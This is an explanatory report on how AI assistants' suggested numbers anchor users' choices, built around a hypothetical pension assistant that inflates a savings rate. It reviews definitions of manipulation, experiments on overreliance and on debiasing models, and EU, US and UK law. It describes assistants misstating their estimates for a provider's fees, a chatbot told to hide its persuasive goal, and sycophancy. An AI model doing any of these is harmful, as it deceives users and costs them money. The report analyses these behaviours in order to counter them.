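- **Inflated for his good:** the provider wants Paul to end up at 10%, so the assistant calls 14% its best estimate.
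- **Inflated for fees:** the assistant also calls 14% its best estimate, but because the provider charges 1% of his savings each year.
- **Copied:** the assistant suggests 14% without explanation, because that figure was common in its training data.

The honest estimate takes Paul to 8%, and each of the others takes him to 10%. A provider that wants him to reach a certain rate can work out what to suggest:

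suggestion = starting point + (target − starting point) / weight

Here that gives 6 + (10 − 6) / 0.5 = 14. On a salary of 50,000, Paul saves 1,000 a year more than he would with honest advice. Ignoring investment growth, that adds 10,000 to his pension after ten years, and the provider collects 100 a year on that amount.

The definitions give these verdicts on whether the provider or its assistant has manipulated him:

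| Source of the figure | Hidden influence | Leading astray | Too little reflection | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest estimate | No | No | No | No |
| Inflated for his good | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Inflated for fees | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Copied | No | No | Possibly | Depends on the provider |

The honest estimate passes even though it may work partly as an anchor. Paul knows that the assistant is advising him, nobody is concealing anything, and the explanation gives him something to think about. For Klenk, the provider must also have included the explanation because it informs Paul, and not just because it raises sales.

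Paul sees the same words in both cases of an inflated figure, so the two cases are equivalent under a definition based only on his reflection. The verdict is "probably" because Paul may reflect at length, but from a false premise. Someone could still separate the cases by arguing that a provider with a financial interest owes him more opportunity to reflect. That argument depends on what "sufficiently" means, which Sunstein's definition doesn't settle.

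The figure inflated for Paul's good is a close call for Noggle. It counts as manipulation because the assistant presents 14% as its best estimate, and the provider doesn't believe that it is. If the screen had shown 14% only as an example, like the 20% increase in the emails that Choi and colleagues tested, the verdict might change. The provider would then be moving Paul toward the rate it thinks is right without telling him anything false. Noggle calls this kind of influence non-rational counselling and doesn't consider it manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would probably still object, because Paul doesn't know why the screen shows 14%.

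### Inflating a figure for the user's own good

In this example, the paternalistic provider gets Paul to the rate it thinks best, and the honest one doesn't. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms people; if it were, the paternalistic provider would have done nothing objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. The friend may have done the right thing overall, but an honest way to help would have been better. On this view, manipulation always counts against an action, though other considerations can outweigh it.

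The provider did have an honest alternative. The assistant could have suggested 10% and added that people often settle for less than they need. That might have moved Paul less, but because the option was available, the inflated figure is harder to excuse than the friend's desperate measure.

Inflating the suggestion also makes other users save too much. Ines has already worked out that she needs to save 10%, so a suggestion of 14% moves her to 12%, and she gives up 1,000 a year that she could sensibly have spent. A user who trusts the assistant completely saves 14% and gives up 2,000. The policy works as intended only on people who underuse advice, and it does the most harm to those who trust the assistant most.

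Bovens is less worried about a nudge that helps people act on their own preferences, as when someone wants to save more but never gets round to it. He is more troubled by nudging a person who has thought about it and rightly believes that the usual advice doesn't apply to her. A saver with a serious illness, for example, may have good reason to spend more now. Bovens also warns that nudging may have to increase over time to keep its effect, like a teacher who has to shout louder each year. If Paul learns that the assistant adds four points to its estimates, he will start subtracting them, and the provider will have to add more.

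### When nobody meant to manipulate

The definitions differ most on the copied figure. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require someone to have hidden the influence intentionally, and Noggle requires someone to have tried to lead Paul astray, but neither happened. Sunstein doesn't mention intention in his definition, and 14% without an explanation gives Paul little to reflect on, although he could ask the assistant for its reasons.

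Klenk's definition is harder to apply because it requires an aim. The model may have none in the relevant sense, but the provider might. If the provider wants users to adopt the assistant's suggestions and doesn't care whether those suggestions reveal any reasons, its influence is careless. If it only wanted to answer questions and did so badly, the case for calling it manipulation is weaker. Klenk also suggests that machines may be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most can't understand what it is for one thing to be a reason for another. Klenk was writing in 2021, before today's assistants, which can explain at length why someone should save more. It is still disputable whether they give those explanations in order to reveal reasons.

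A savings app might show 6%, 10% and 14% to different users and automatically keep whichever figure brings in the most money. If 14% wins, nobody at the company chose it or knows that it is too high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible views of such a system. One is that manipulation never requires intent. Another is that it always does, so the app isn't manipulating anyone. A third is that technology manipulates only in a looser sense. A fourth is that the app is manipulative because its designers didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

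If we ignore intent altogether, we risk counting accidents as manipulation. If a printer's error turned 10% into 14% on a paper form, the form would shift people's choices just as much, but hardly anyone would say that it had manipulated them. The copied figure is much like the misprint, but the app keeps 14% because that figure changes what people do, and the company set the app up to work that way.

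Requiring a fully formed plan to deceive would be too strict, however. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation needs only the aim of getting someone to do what you want, combined with recklessness about how you do it. This standard can apply to a company that discovers a profitable bias and doesn't correct it. The copied 14% may be an innocent mistake in its first month. Once an employee reports that it is too high and raises fees, a company that keeps it to collect the extra fees is at least reckless.

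Intention can also be divided between people and a model. In the index-fund experiment, Greubel and colleagues gave the chatbot only an aim, and it generated the arguments itself. An operator who gives that kind of instruction can't avoid responsibility by saying it never asked for a misleading argument.

### Which facts matter most

Anne Barnhill suggests that people working on practical questions don't always need to agree on a definition of manipulation. They can pick out the feature of an influence that made someone call it manipulative, and ask whether that feature is a problem. In Paul's case, changing one fact at a time shows how much each one matters.

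Suppose the provider still earns its 1% fee, but the assistant suggests 10% and gives its real reasons. None of the four definitions counts this as manipulation merely because the provider profits. The provider's financial interest matters mainly as a warning, since it makes a dishonest figure more likely and suggests whether that figure will be too high or too low. Banchio similarly argues that any assistant's power to steer users helps them when its objectives match theirs but can mislead them when they don't.

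Whether the number is the provider's honest estimate matters more. If the provider knowingly raises it from 10% to 14% and changes nothing else, the suggestion comes closer to manipulation under all four definitions, whoever benefits. An honest estimate can still be wrong, and a sincere provider with a poor model could do Paul more harm than a dishonest one with a small fee.

Paul can check the number himself if he can see what it is based on. If the assistant shows that it calculated 14% by assuming he will retire at 55, he can tell it that he plans to work until 67. But the explanation has to be the real one. An invented justification, like the one Claude gave for the $160 T-shirt, would only make an inflated rate more convincing.

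The ease of refusing does little to separate the four versions, because Paul can type a different number in all of them. It has more effect on how much harm a bad number does, and making refusal difficult can be a problem in itself. Some philosophers also count any pressure short of coercion, such as nagging, as manipulation. They could object if the assistant changed Paul's contribution by itself, made him phone to reverse it and asked him three times whether he was sure, even if it had chosen the 10% rate honestly.

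## What weakens the pull of a suggestion without losing the help?

Paul could protect himself from bad suggestions by never asking an assistant anything, but he would lose the good ones too. A remedy therefore needs two scores: how much it improves decisions when the AI is wrong, and how much it worsens them when the AI is right. If it adds *g* points to accuracy in the first case and costs *l* points in the second, it pays off when the AI is wrong more often than this:

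break-even error rate = *l* / (*g* + *l*)

Suppose a remedy raises users' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right. If all mistakes are equally serious, the remedy is worth using when the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time.

### Warnings and counterarguments

The simplest remedy is a warning, but in 1996 Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that people still anchored after being told that a number could influence them. Later replications by Röseler and colleagues also suggested this. Yocco concludes that telling users to trust their own judgement won't work while the AI's number is on the screen.

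That may be too pessimistic for AI advice, which people can at least check. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two hard logic questions and asked them to estimate by eye the number of objects in two photographed jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers controlled whether the advice was good, and compared ordinary advice with three alternatives. One added a reminder to verify the information, another highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and a third gave the reasoning without the final answer. On the logic questions, people whose first answers differed from the AI's responded as follows.

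| Form of advice | Followed advice that would help | Rejected advice that wouldn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and only on the logic questions. On the jar task, withholding the final number raised the share of people who did not move toward worse advice from 15% to 43%. But it cut the share who moved toward better advice from 91% to 67%, and people spent much longer on the advice. None of the alternatives significantly improved final accuracy on either task. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

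Asking people for reasons against a number has a better record than warning them about it. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or a low price. The price had less effect on experts who first had to give reasons against it. The researchers designed this remedy to counter selective recall, an explanation of anchoring that has since lost support, so it may work for some other reason. Their study also shows only that objections brought the valuations of the high-price and low-price groups closer together. An assistant can quickly produce objections to any savings rate, even a sensible one, which might lead Paul to reject good advice.

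### Answering before the AI does

People can also commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others saw them only after answering, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

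When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who faced one of the three obstacles. The obstacles raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI picked it 49% of the time. Across all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with the obstacles (57%) as without them (56%). Those averages imply that the obstacles lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. At those rates, the obstacles improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. It was wrong 25% of the time, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

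The three obstacles did not differ significantly in effect, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they liked most. When Buçinca and colleagues scored the whole task, including the replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited significantly from the obstacles when the AI was wrong. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

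Answering first had more encouraging results in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Trainee teachers in China read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations matched an expert panel's answers, and half contained a plausible mistake.

| Quality of the recommendation | Correct when answering first | Correct when seeing the AI first |
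|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Going by these percentages, answering first helps more than it hurts if the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. But the one-point loss is uncertain, and the confidence interval includes a loss of roughly 12 points, which would raise the break-even error rate to about 43%. The trainees did sometimes change their first answers. They corrected a wrong answer in 19.5% of the cases with good advice and abandoned a right one in 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice.

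Some evidence for having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion is weaker than it looks. In the simulated court cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants more accurately before seeing a wrong AI assessment than after. That comparison shows that seeing bad advice harms accuracy, but not whether people who answer first keep a good answer once the AI contradicts it.

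When an AI is reliable, users who answer before seeing its suggestion may do worse. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases and an AI that did about as well alone as the doctors did with its help. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85% overall, and those who wrote down their own assessment first scored 82%, not a significant difference. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher.

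Answering first seems mainly to protect people from bad advice. It raises overall accuracy when bad advice is common, as it was in Yan's experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest and concluded that answering first doesn't necessarily make people better at recognising bad advice.

### The cost of friction

Designers call deliberate obstacles like these "friction". Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six kinds with an ordinary chatbot and with no AI. Their 24 participants wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words in each condition. The six modified chatbots:

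- required prompts of at least 20 words and kept replies to about half the prompt's length
- made users draft their own answer before replying
- blurred the reply unless users held down four keys at once
- hid the reply again after 15 seconds
- gave one sentence at a time
- replied only with questions

All six increased workload, frustration and writing time. Writing the paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the long-prompt version. Every version was slower on average than writing without AI, so the friction cancelled out any time the chatbot had saved.

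In return, participants felt that the writing was more their own, and with five of the six versions they remembered more of it. The exception was the version that made them draft an answer first, which also caused the smallest rise in frustration. Some people got round the rules, including one who padded prompts with strings of repeated letters and another who pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Chen and Gero did not test whether friction helped people reject bad advice, so their study is much better evidence of its drawbacks than of its benefits. Spending three extra minutes on a pension decision would be reasonable, but adding that delay to every message would be a heavy burden.

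### Ranges, second opinions, blank boxes and shuffled lists

Yocco suggests showing a price as $130 to $170 instead of $150, provided the range reflects something real, such as outcomes in similar cases. This makes sense because how much weight a number deserves depends on how accurate it is, and a single figure doesn't show that. But Yocco reports no test of the idea, and a range can be as biased as a single number. If a provider inflates a suggestion from 10% to 14% and shows it as "12% to 16%", Paul still gets an inflated suggestion.

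The closest evidence comes from Bo and colleagues, who highlighted uncertain words. In the jar task, the highlighting reduced the share of people who fully adopted a helpful number from 47% to 30%. It also reduced full adoption of unhelpful numbers, though that result was borderline. Showing uncertainty seems to have made people more cautious in general rather than better at telling good numbers from bad.

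A second opinion reduces the weight users give the first, but it doesn't necessarily increase the weight they give their own view. When Liu and Sinchaisri's participants saw one number from an organisation's AI, they gave it a weight of 0.65 and their own forecast 0.35. When they also saw a personal assistant's number, they gave the organisation's 0.37, the assistant's 0.28 and their own forecast still 0.35. Suppose the organisation's figure is 4 points too high. It raises the final answer by 2.6 points when shown alone and by about 1.5 points when the second figure is accurate. If both figures are 4 points too high, the error is again 2.6 points.

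Shared mistakes also limit how much averaging improves accuracy. If two equally accurate AIs each have a typical error of 10, averaging their estimates reduces it to 7.1 when their errors are unrelated, but only to 9.5 when the correlation between their errors is 0.8.

A blank box removes both the default and the anchor, but it also removes the help for people who would never have filled it in, such as employees who save only because their employer enrolled them. A compromise is to leave the box empty and put the suggestion behind a button, much like the click-to-see version that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Users can still get the number, or they can enter their own without first deleting one. The emissions experiment suggests that this extra step matters, because people rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to enter a correction.

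Shuffling the options protects users as a group more than it protects any one of them. If an assistant lists 6%, 9% and 12% in random order, Ines may still favour whichever she reads first, but the assistant no longer pushes everyone towards the same option. Shuffling also discards any information in the order, which would make a ranked list of 40 hotels less useful. Shuffling a short list may not achieve much, since position alone had only a small effect on the choice of e-books.

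### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested two kinds of notice on 1,500 UK adults. Participants gave their opinion on a policy before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend, its method of persuasion and the order to conceal its goal.

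| Notice | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and persuasive purpose | 6.3 points |

The AI label added almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Revealing the purpose halved the persuasive effect. It also made people argue back more, rate the conversation as more manipulative and think worse of the campaign behind it.

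The "Sponsored" labels on e-books had no such clear effect. If they had halved the increase caused by the chatbot's arguments, choices of sponsored books would have fallen by about 17 points, which is more than the results make plausible. The labels were probably less effective, for several possible reasons.

One difference is that the political notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, so people knew what kind of argument to expect, whereas the e-book and bank notices revealed little more than a motive. To correct for an inflated savings rate, Paul would need to know that the assistant adds four points, not just that its provider earns fees.

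The decisions also differed. People had recorded an opinion just before the political conversation and could resist persuasion by keeping it. The e-book readers had to choose something, and many probably had no favourite to fall back on. They also needed the chatbot to find a book, and the investors needed help with confusing fees, whereas nobody had asked to be persuaded about a policy. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is a guess.

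Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far people's views moved but didn't assess whether the change was justified. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so the notice may have led some people to dismiss sound arguments. The effect might also fade once such notices become familiar, and whether a notice is honest depends on the company that writes it.

### Changing what the model sees and how it answers

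Telling an AI to analyse a problem independently may not stop the user's guess from influencing its answer. In a study by Everett and colleagues, when doctors submitted their own assessment along with a case, the instructions told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering that assessment. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen the doctor's ideas. The second opinion given to doctors who answered first may therefore have partly repeated their own views.

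Withholding the information that biases a model works better than telling the model not to be biased. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two older models 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing about cleaning. Every prompt contained both sides, and only their order and which one was labelled as the user's changed. Both models favoured the user. When told not to, GPT-4.1 favoured the other party instead.

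The researchers then showed each model the verdict of a copy that hadn't been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 adopted that verdict 79% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B did so 85% of the time. Seeing the verdict greatly reduced the bias but did not remove it, because both models rejected the verdict more often when it went against the user.

Ines can do something similar by starting a new chat and leaving out her 6%. She should still mention the debts or plans behind that figure, because the advice would be worse without them. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* likewise suggests a neutral first prompt and separate first judgements, but only as ideas to test.

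Designers can also use Christian and Mazor's method to audit an assistant for bias. Christian and Mazor ran each dispute four times, varying which account came first and which side was the user's. A designer could similarly ask the assistant for a savings rate with the options in both orders and with guesses of 6% and 12% in the prompt. If the recommendation changes while the user's circumstances stay the same, the designer has found a bias before it reaches users. Averaging the answers over both orders can cancel much of the order effect, though it requires running the model more than once.

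Asking one model for several estimates is less promising. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this approach in more than 31,000 planned trials. The first stage compared single answers with sets of five weighted estimates, across anchoring and four other groups of biases. Of 45 planned tests, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect was clearly larger than the smallest size Jhang had decided in advance would matter, and it was an increase in one model's error.

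A later stage, on probability and framing problems, measured the effects of two parts of the method separately. Asking models to attach weights to their estimates raised three kinds of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using those weights in the average, instead of counting every estimate equally, changed the errors by less than 0.1 points.

Five estimates in one reply aren't independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones already in its context. In one example, a model put the probability of a statement at 2% when asked directly. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

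### A protocol for choosing a savings rate

The remedies can be combined for a single decision. Nobody has tested the whole sequence below, and the evidence for its steps varies.

| Step | What Ines does | What a designer can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes down a rate and her reason for it | Ask for the user's figure before showing the assistant's | Tested with AI advice; mainly protects against bad suggestions |
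| 2 | Starts a new chat with her facts but not her figure | Keep the user's figure out of the model's prompt | Tested on medical cases and disputes, not savings |
| 3 | Asks for the calculation and a range | Let users change the assumptions | Only plausible |
| 4 | Asks a second assistant that uses a different method | Repeat the question with the options reversed | Partly tested; fails if the sources share an error |
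| 5 | Lists reasons why the rate may be too high or too low | Ask for objections before the user confirms | Tested on car prices, without AI |
| 6 | Finds out what the provider earns from her choice | Disclose any instruction to promote a product or rate | Tested on political opinions; weaker results for purchases |
| 7 | Types her rate into an empty box | Put the suggestion behind a button | Only plausible |

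Suppose Ines is 35, earns 50,000 and wants to retire at 62 with 250,000 in today's money. She writes down 8% because it seems affordable. The assistant, which hasn't seen her figure, calculates the rate she needs like this:

rate = target / (salary × ((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1) / *r*)

Here *r* is the yearly growth of her savings above inflation and *n* is the number of years she saves. With 3% growth and 27 years, the answer is 12.3%. Growth of 2% gives 14.1% and growth of 4% gives 10.6%, so she knows what each end of the range means. She can also check the formula herself, which matters because in five studies cited by *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem.

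A second assistant suggests 12%, but it also assumed 3% growth, so she treats its answer as a check on the arithmetic and not as another opinion. When she looks for reasons 12.3% might be too high, she realises she wouldn't mind working longer. Retiring at 65 would lower the rate to 10.5%, but a career break would raise it. The provider earns a percentage of her savings, so she checks that neither the growth rate nor the target was chosen to push the figure up.

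She takes an evening to decide, although the evidence for avoiding time pressure is weak. She types 11% and plans to retire at 64, which would give her about 249,000 at 3% growth. If she had just gone halfway from her 8% to the assistant's 12.3% and still planned to retire at 62, she would have been more than 40,000 short.

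## What do the law and developers' own rules require?

Few people will go through seven steps to choose a savings rate, so the legal limits on providers matter for everyone else. The European Union has banned some manipulative AI systems, but the ban applies only if the harm is significant. A provider that suggests inflated savings rates to earn fees is therefore more likely to break older laws on selling and financial advice.

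### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Both the company that supplies a system and a business that uses it can break the ban, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so large, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading of the ban.

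In the earlier example, the provider thinks Paul should save 10% but has its assistant call 14% its best estimate, because the provider charges 1% of his savings each year. A regulator would have to prove that this conduct meets every element of the ban.

**Technique.** The prohibition applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A visible number is hardly subliminal, though the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases to undermine people's free choice, and they can qualify even if the provider intends no harm. An anchor could fit this description, but deception is probably easier to prove here because the provider doesn't believe the estimate its assistant gives.

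The ban can also cover a system that learned to manipulate people during training, even if nobody intended it. It could therefore apply to the app that tests several savings rates and keeps the most profitable one. The guidelines are more lenient about incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions. They also largely excuse ordinary false statements by a model if the company warned users and built in safeguards. A 14% figure that the model copied from its training data would therefore probably fall outside the ban.

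Either an **objective or an effect** is enough. An internal memo about raising fees would show the objective. Without such a memo, a regulator could rely on the effect, and an experiment that randomly varied the suggested rate would be good evidence of it. The regulator doesn't have to wait for the effect to occur if existing research shows that it is likely.

The technique must cause **material distortion**, which means leading people to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Paul saves 10% instead of the 8% he would have chosen after honest advice, so this element appears to be met. Authorities normally consider the average member of the affected group, but they can consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. The provider can't simply reply that an average person would have ignored the number. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted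 that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions.

**Impaired informed decision.** The distortion must also result from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. For the Commission, an informed decision includes understanding the options, the risks and benefits of each, and the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. Hardly anyone who has just read a suggested number meets that demanding standard, but the impairment must also be substantial and go beyond lawful persuasion. A false estimate from a trusted adviser might well qualify, while an honest list that happens to start with 14% almost certainly wouldn't.

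Financial loss counts as **significant harm**, and the Commission gives the example of a chatbot that offers fraudulent products. Paul's loss is much less obvious, because he still owns the extra savings and has ended up at the rate the provider privately thinks is right for him. Ines has a stronger complaint, since the inflated figure makes her save 1,000 a year more than she needs to.

### Small losses to many people

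Even Ines's loss may be too small. Ignoring investment growth, the provider earns 10 from her extra savings in the first year and 10 more each year after that, for a total of 550 over ten years. That is about 1% of one year's salary. If a million people were in her position, the provider would collect 550 million.

A regulator may not be able to add up users' losses, even though the AI Act mentions harm to a "group of persons", because the guidelines also require the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case. On that reading, causing a million losses of 550 each would not break the ban, while causing one customer to lose her life savings to a fraudulent fund could. A regulator might have a stronger case with the users who trusted the assistant completely, because they save 14% and some may have to borrow at credit card rates to cover their bills.

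Without the threshold, a ban with such high fines could reach a great deal of ordinary advertising. But the threshold also leaves out a common kind of consumer harm, small losses spread across many people. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion a year at least, or about €18 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people.

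### EU rules on selling and interfaces

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 does not require significant harm. The Commission explains in its AI guidelines that a practice need only be likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a transaction, and that even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts that decision. If the assistant tells customers that an inflated 14% is its best estimate, the provider therefore faces much more legal risk under this directive than under the AI Act.

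Consumer law is harder to apply to steering that involves no false statement. Zac and Gal note that it has traditionally focused on false claims, omissions and recognisable advertisements, whereas chatbots can influence shoppers through selection and wording alone. They still think consumer law can cover subtle steering. They also report that a neutral language model detected manipulative framing in their shopping conversations with moderate accuracy, which could make it cheaper for regulators to look for such framing.

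Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the article applies only to platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers. So it adds little or nothing to the rules for a company selling pensions through its own assistant.

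The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 requires traders to get a customer's express consent for any payment on top of the main price. If an online shop preticks a €5 charge for express delivery and the customer doesn't notice, she can claim the €5 back. A prefilled savings rate is different because it sets the size of the main payment instead of adding an extra one. Governments also have reasons not to ban such defaults, since automatic enrolment in pensions depends on them.

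Article 16e, a newer rule in the same directive, covers financial services that people buy at a distance. Since June 2026, EU countries have had to stop traders from using online interfaces that deceive or manipulate customers entering these contracts. The listed practices include making some choices more prominent, repeatedly asking customers to reconsider a decision, and making it harder to cancel than to sign up. National laws have to address at least one of these practices. A large green "14%" button beside a small grey "other amount" link could count as making one choice more prominent. Customers also have a right to speak to a human before they sign a contract if the company uses a chatbot or similar tool.

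### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the directive's main rules and add new ones for digital products. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal. Companies would have 12 months from its entry into force to comply.

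Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It would fill the gap in the Digital Services Act and absorb the special rule for financial services. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. Article 10 is attractive for Paul because it doesn't require significant harm. But it covers how traders design, organise and operate interfaces, so a provider could argue that a figure in a chatbot's reply is content and not part of an interface.

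Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* describes the proposed rules for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. On first use, people would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds, or none. The trader couldn't preset the answer, so a default couldn't sway this choice. A separate duty to provide information should stop shopping agents from becoming "double agents" that serve somebody else. These rules would cover software that can buy a fund for Ines, even if she approves each purchase, but probably not an assistant that only suggests a savings rate.

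The Commission estimates that the whole package could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including wasted time, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but thinks it leaves too much of the work to users. That criticism seems fair for the agent settings, given how little disclosure and labels have helped in some experiments. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA objects that the proposal duplicates existing rules. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect people well when they use AI agents.

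### When a suggestion counts as financial advice

The strictest duties come from financial law, but they depend on what the assistant recommends. Greubel and colleagues explain that under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a chatbot generally gives investment advice if it uses someone's circumstances to recommend buying a particular fund. Recommending only a provider may not count. A suggestion like "Save 12% of your salary" probably doesn't count either, because it doesn't mention an investment, although it may affect Ines's finances more than her choice between two similar funds.

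Once the law applies, using a chatbot doesn't reduce the firm's duties. It must act in the client's best interests, manage its conflicts of interest, check that the product is suitable and consider whether an equivalent one would also suit the client. It may recommend from a limited range, as long as it tells the client. MiFID II also forbids firms from paying staff in ways that encourage them to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to confirm that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI to favour a product. Otherwise, a bank that can't pay its advisers to push a worse fund might instruct its chatbot to push it.

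The AI Act adds little to this. It requires companies to tell people they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, but it doesn't require them to say whose interests the AI serves. Personalised investment advice also isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which carry heavier obligations.

American law makes a similar distinction between kinds of firm and service. Registered investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the client's interests first. Brokers who recommend securities to ordinary customers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which they can't satisfy through disclosure alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has stated that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products would violate the rule. On that view, a broker's chatbot could not lawfully promote the dominated fund in Greubel and colleagues' experiment,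 whatever it disclosed.

### Consumer law in the US and the UK

The main US federal law outside regulated financial advice is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

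The US approach to small losses is more favourable to Ines. In its 1980 policy on unfairness, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so a million losses of 550 could count. The provider would reply that Ines could have avoided her loss by typing another number. That defence is weak if she could not have known that the assistant had inflated the first number, but stronger if the assistant honestly presented 14% as an example.

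Since July 2023, the UK's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces the duty, regards exploiting customers' behavioural biases as a failure of good faith. The duty can apply whether or not a suggested savings rate counts as regulated advice, so it fits Paul's case better than the rules on investment advice do. Its main limit is that it binds only firms within the regulator's remit, so it covers a pension company's chatbot but may not cover a general-purpose assistant that answers the same question.

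General consumer law still covers other businesses. According to Ashurst's *Free agent?*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made clear in March 2026 guidance that the law applies to AI agents as it does to people. The CMA can fine businesses up to 10% of their global turnover. CMS's *AI shopping agents* gives the example of an agent whose provider earns a share of each sale and which shows a false countdown when asking the customer to approve a purchase. A regulator can much more easily prove that a countdown is false than that a savings rate is too high.

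### Enforcement so far

The closest precedent for an inflated number involves an automated adviser. In 2022, three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges about a service that managed clients' investments by algorithm. The SEC found that Schwab had set the amount of cash in clients' portfolios to earn a certain income from it, while telling clients that a disciplined investment method determined the amount. Schwab's own data showed that holding so much cash would leave clients worse off in most market conditions. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings.

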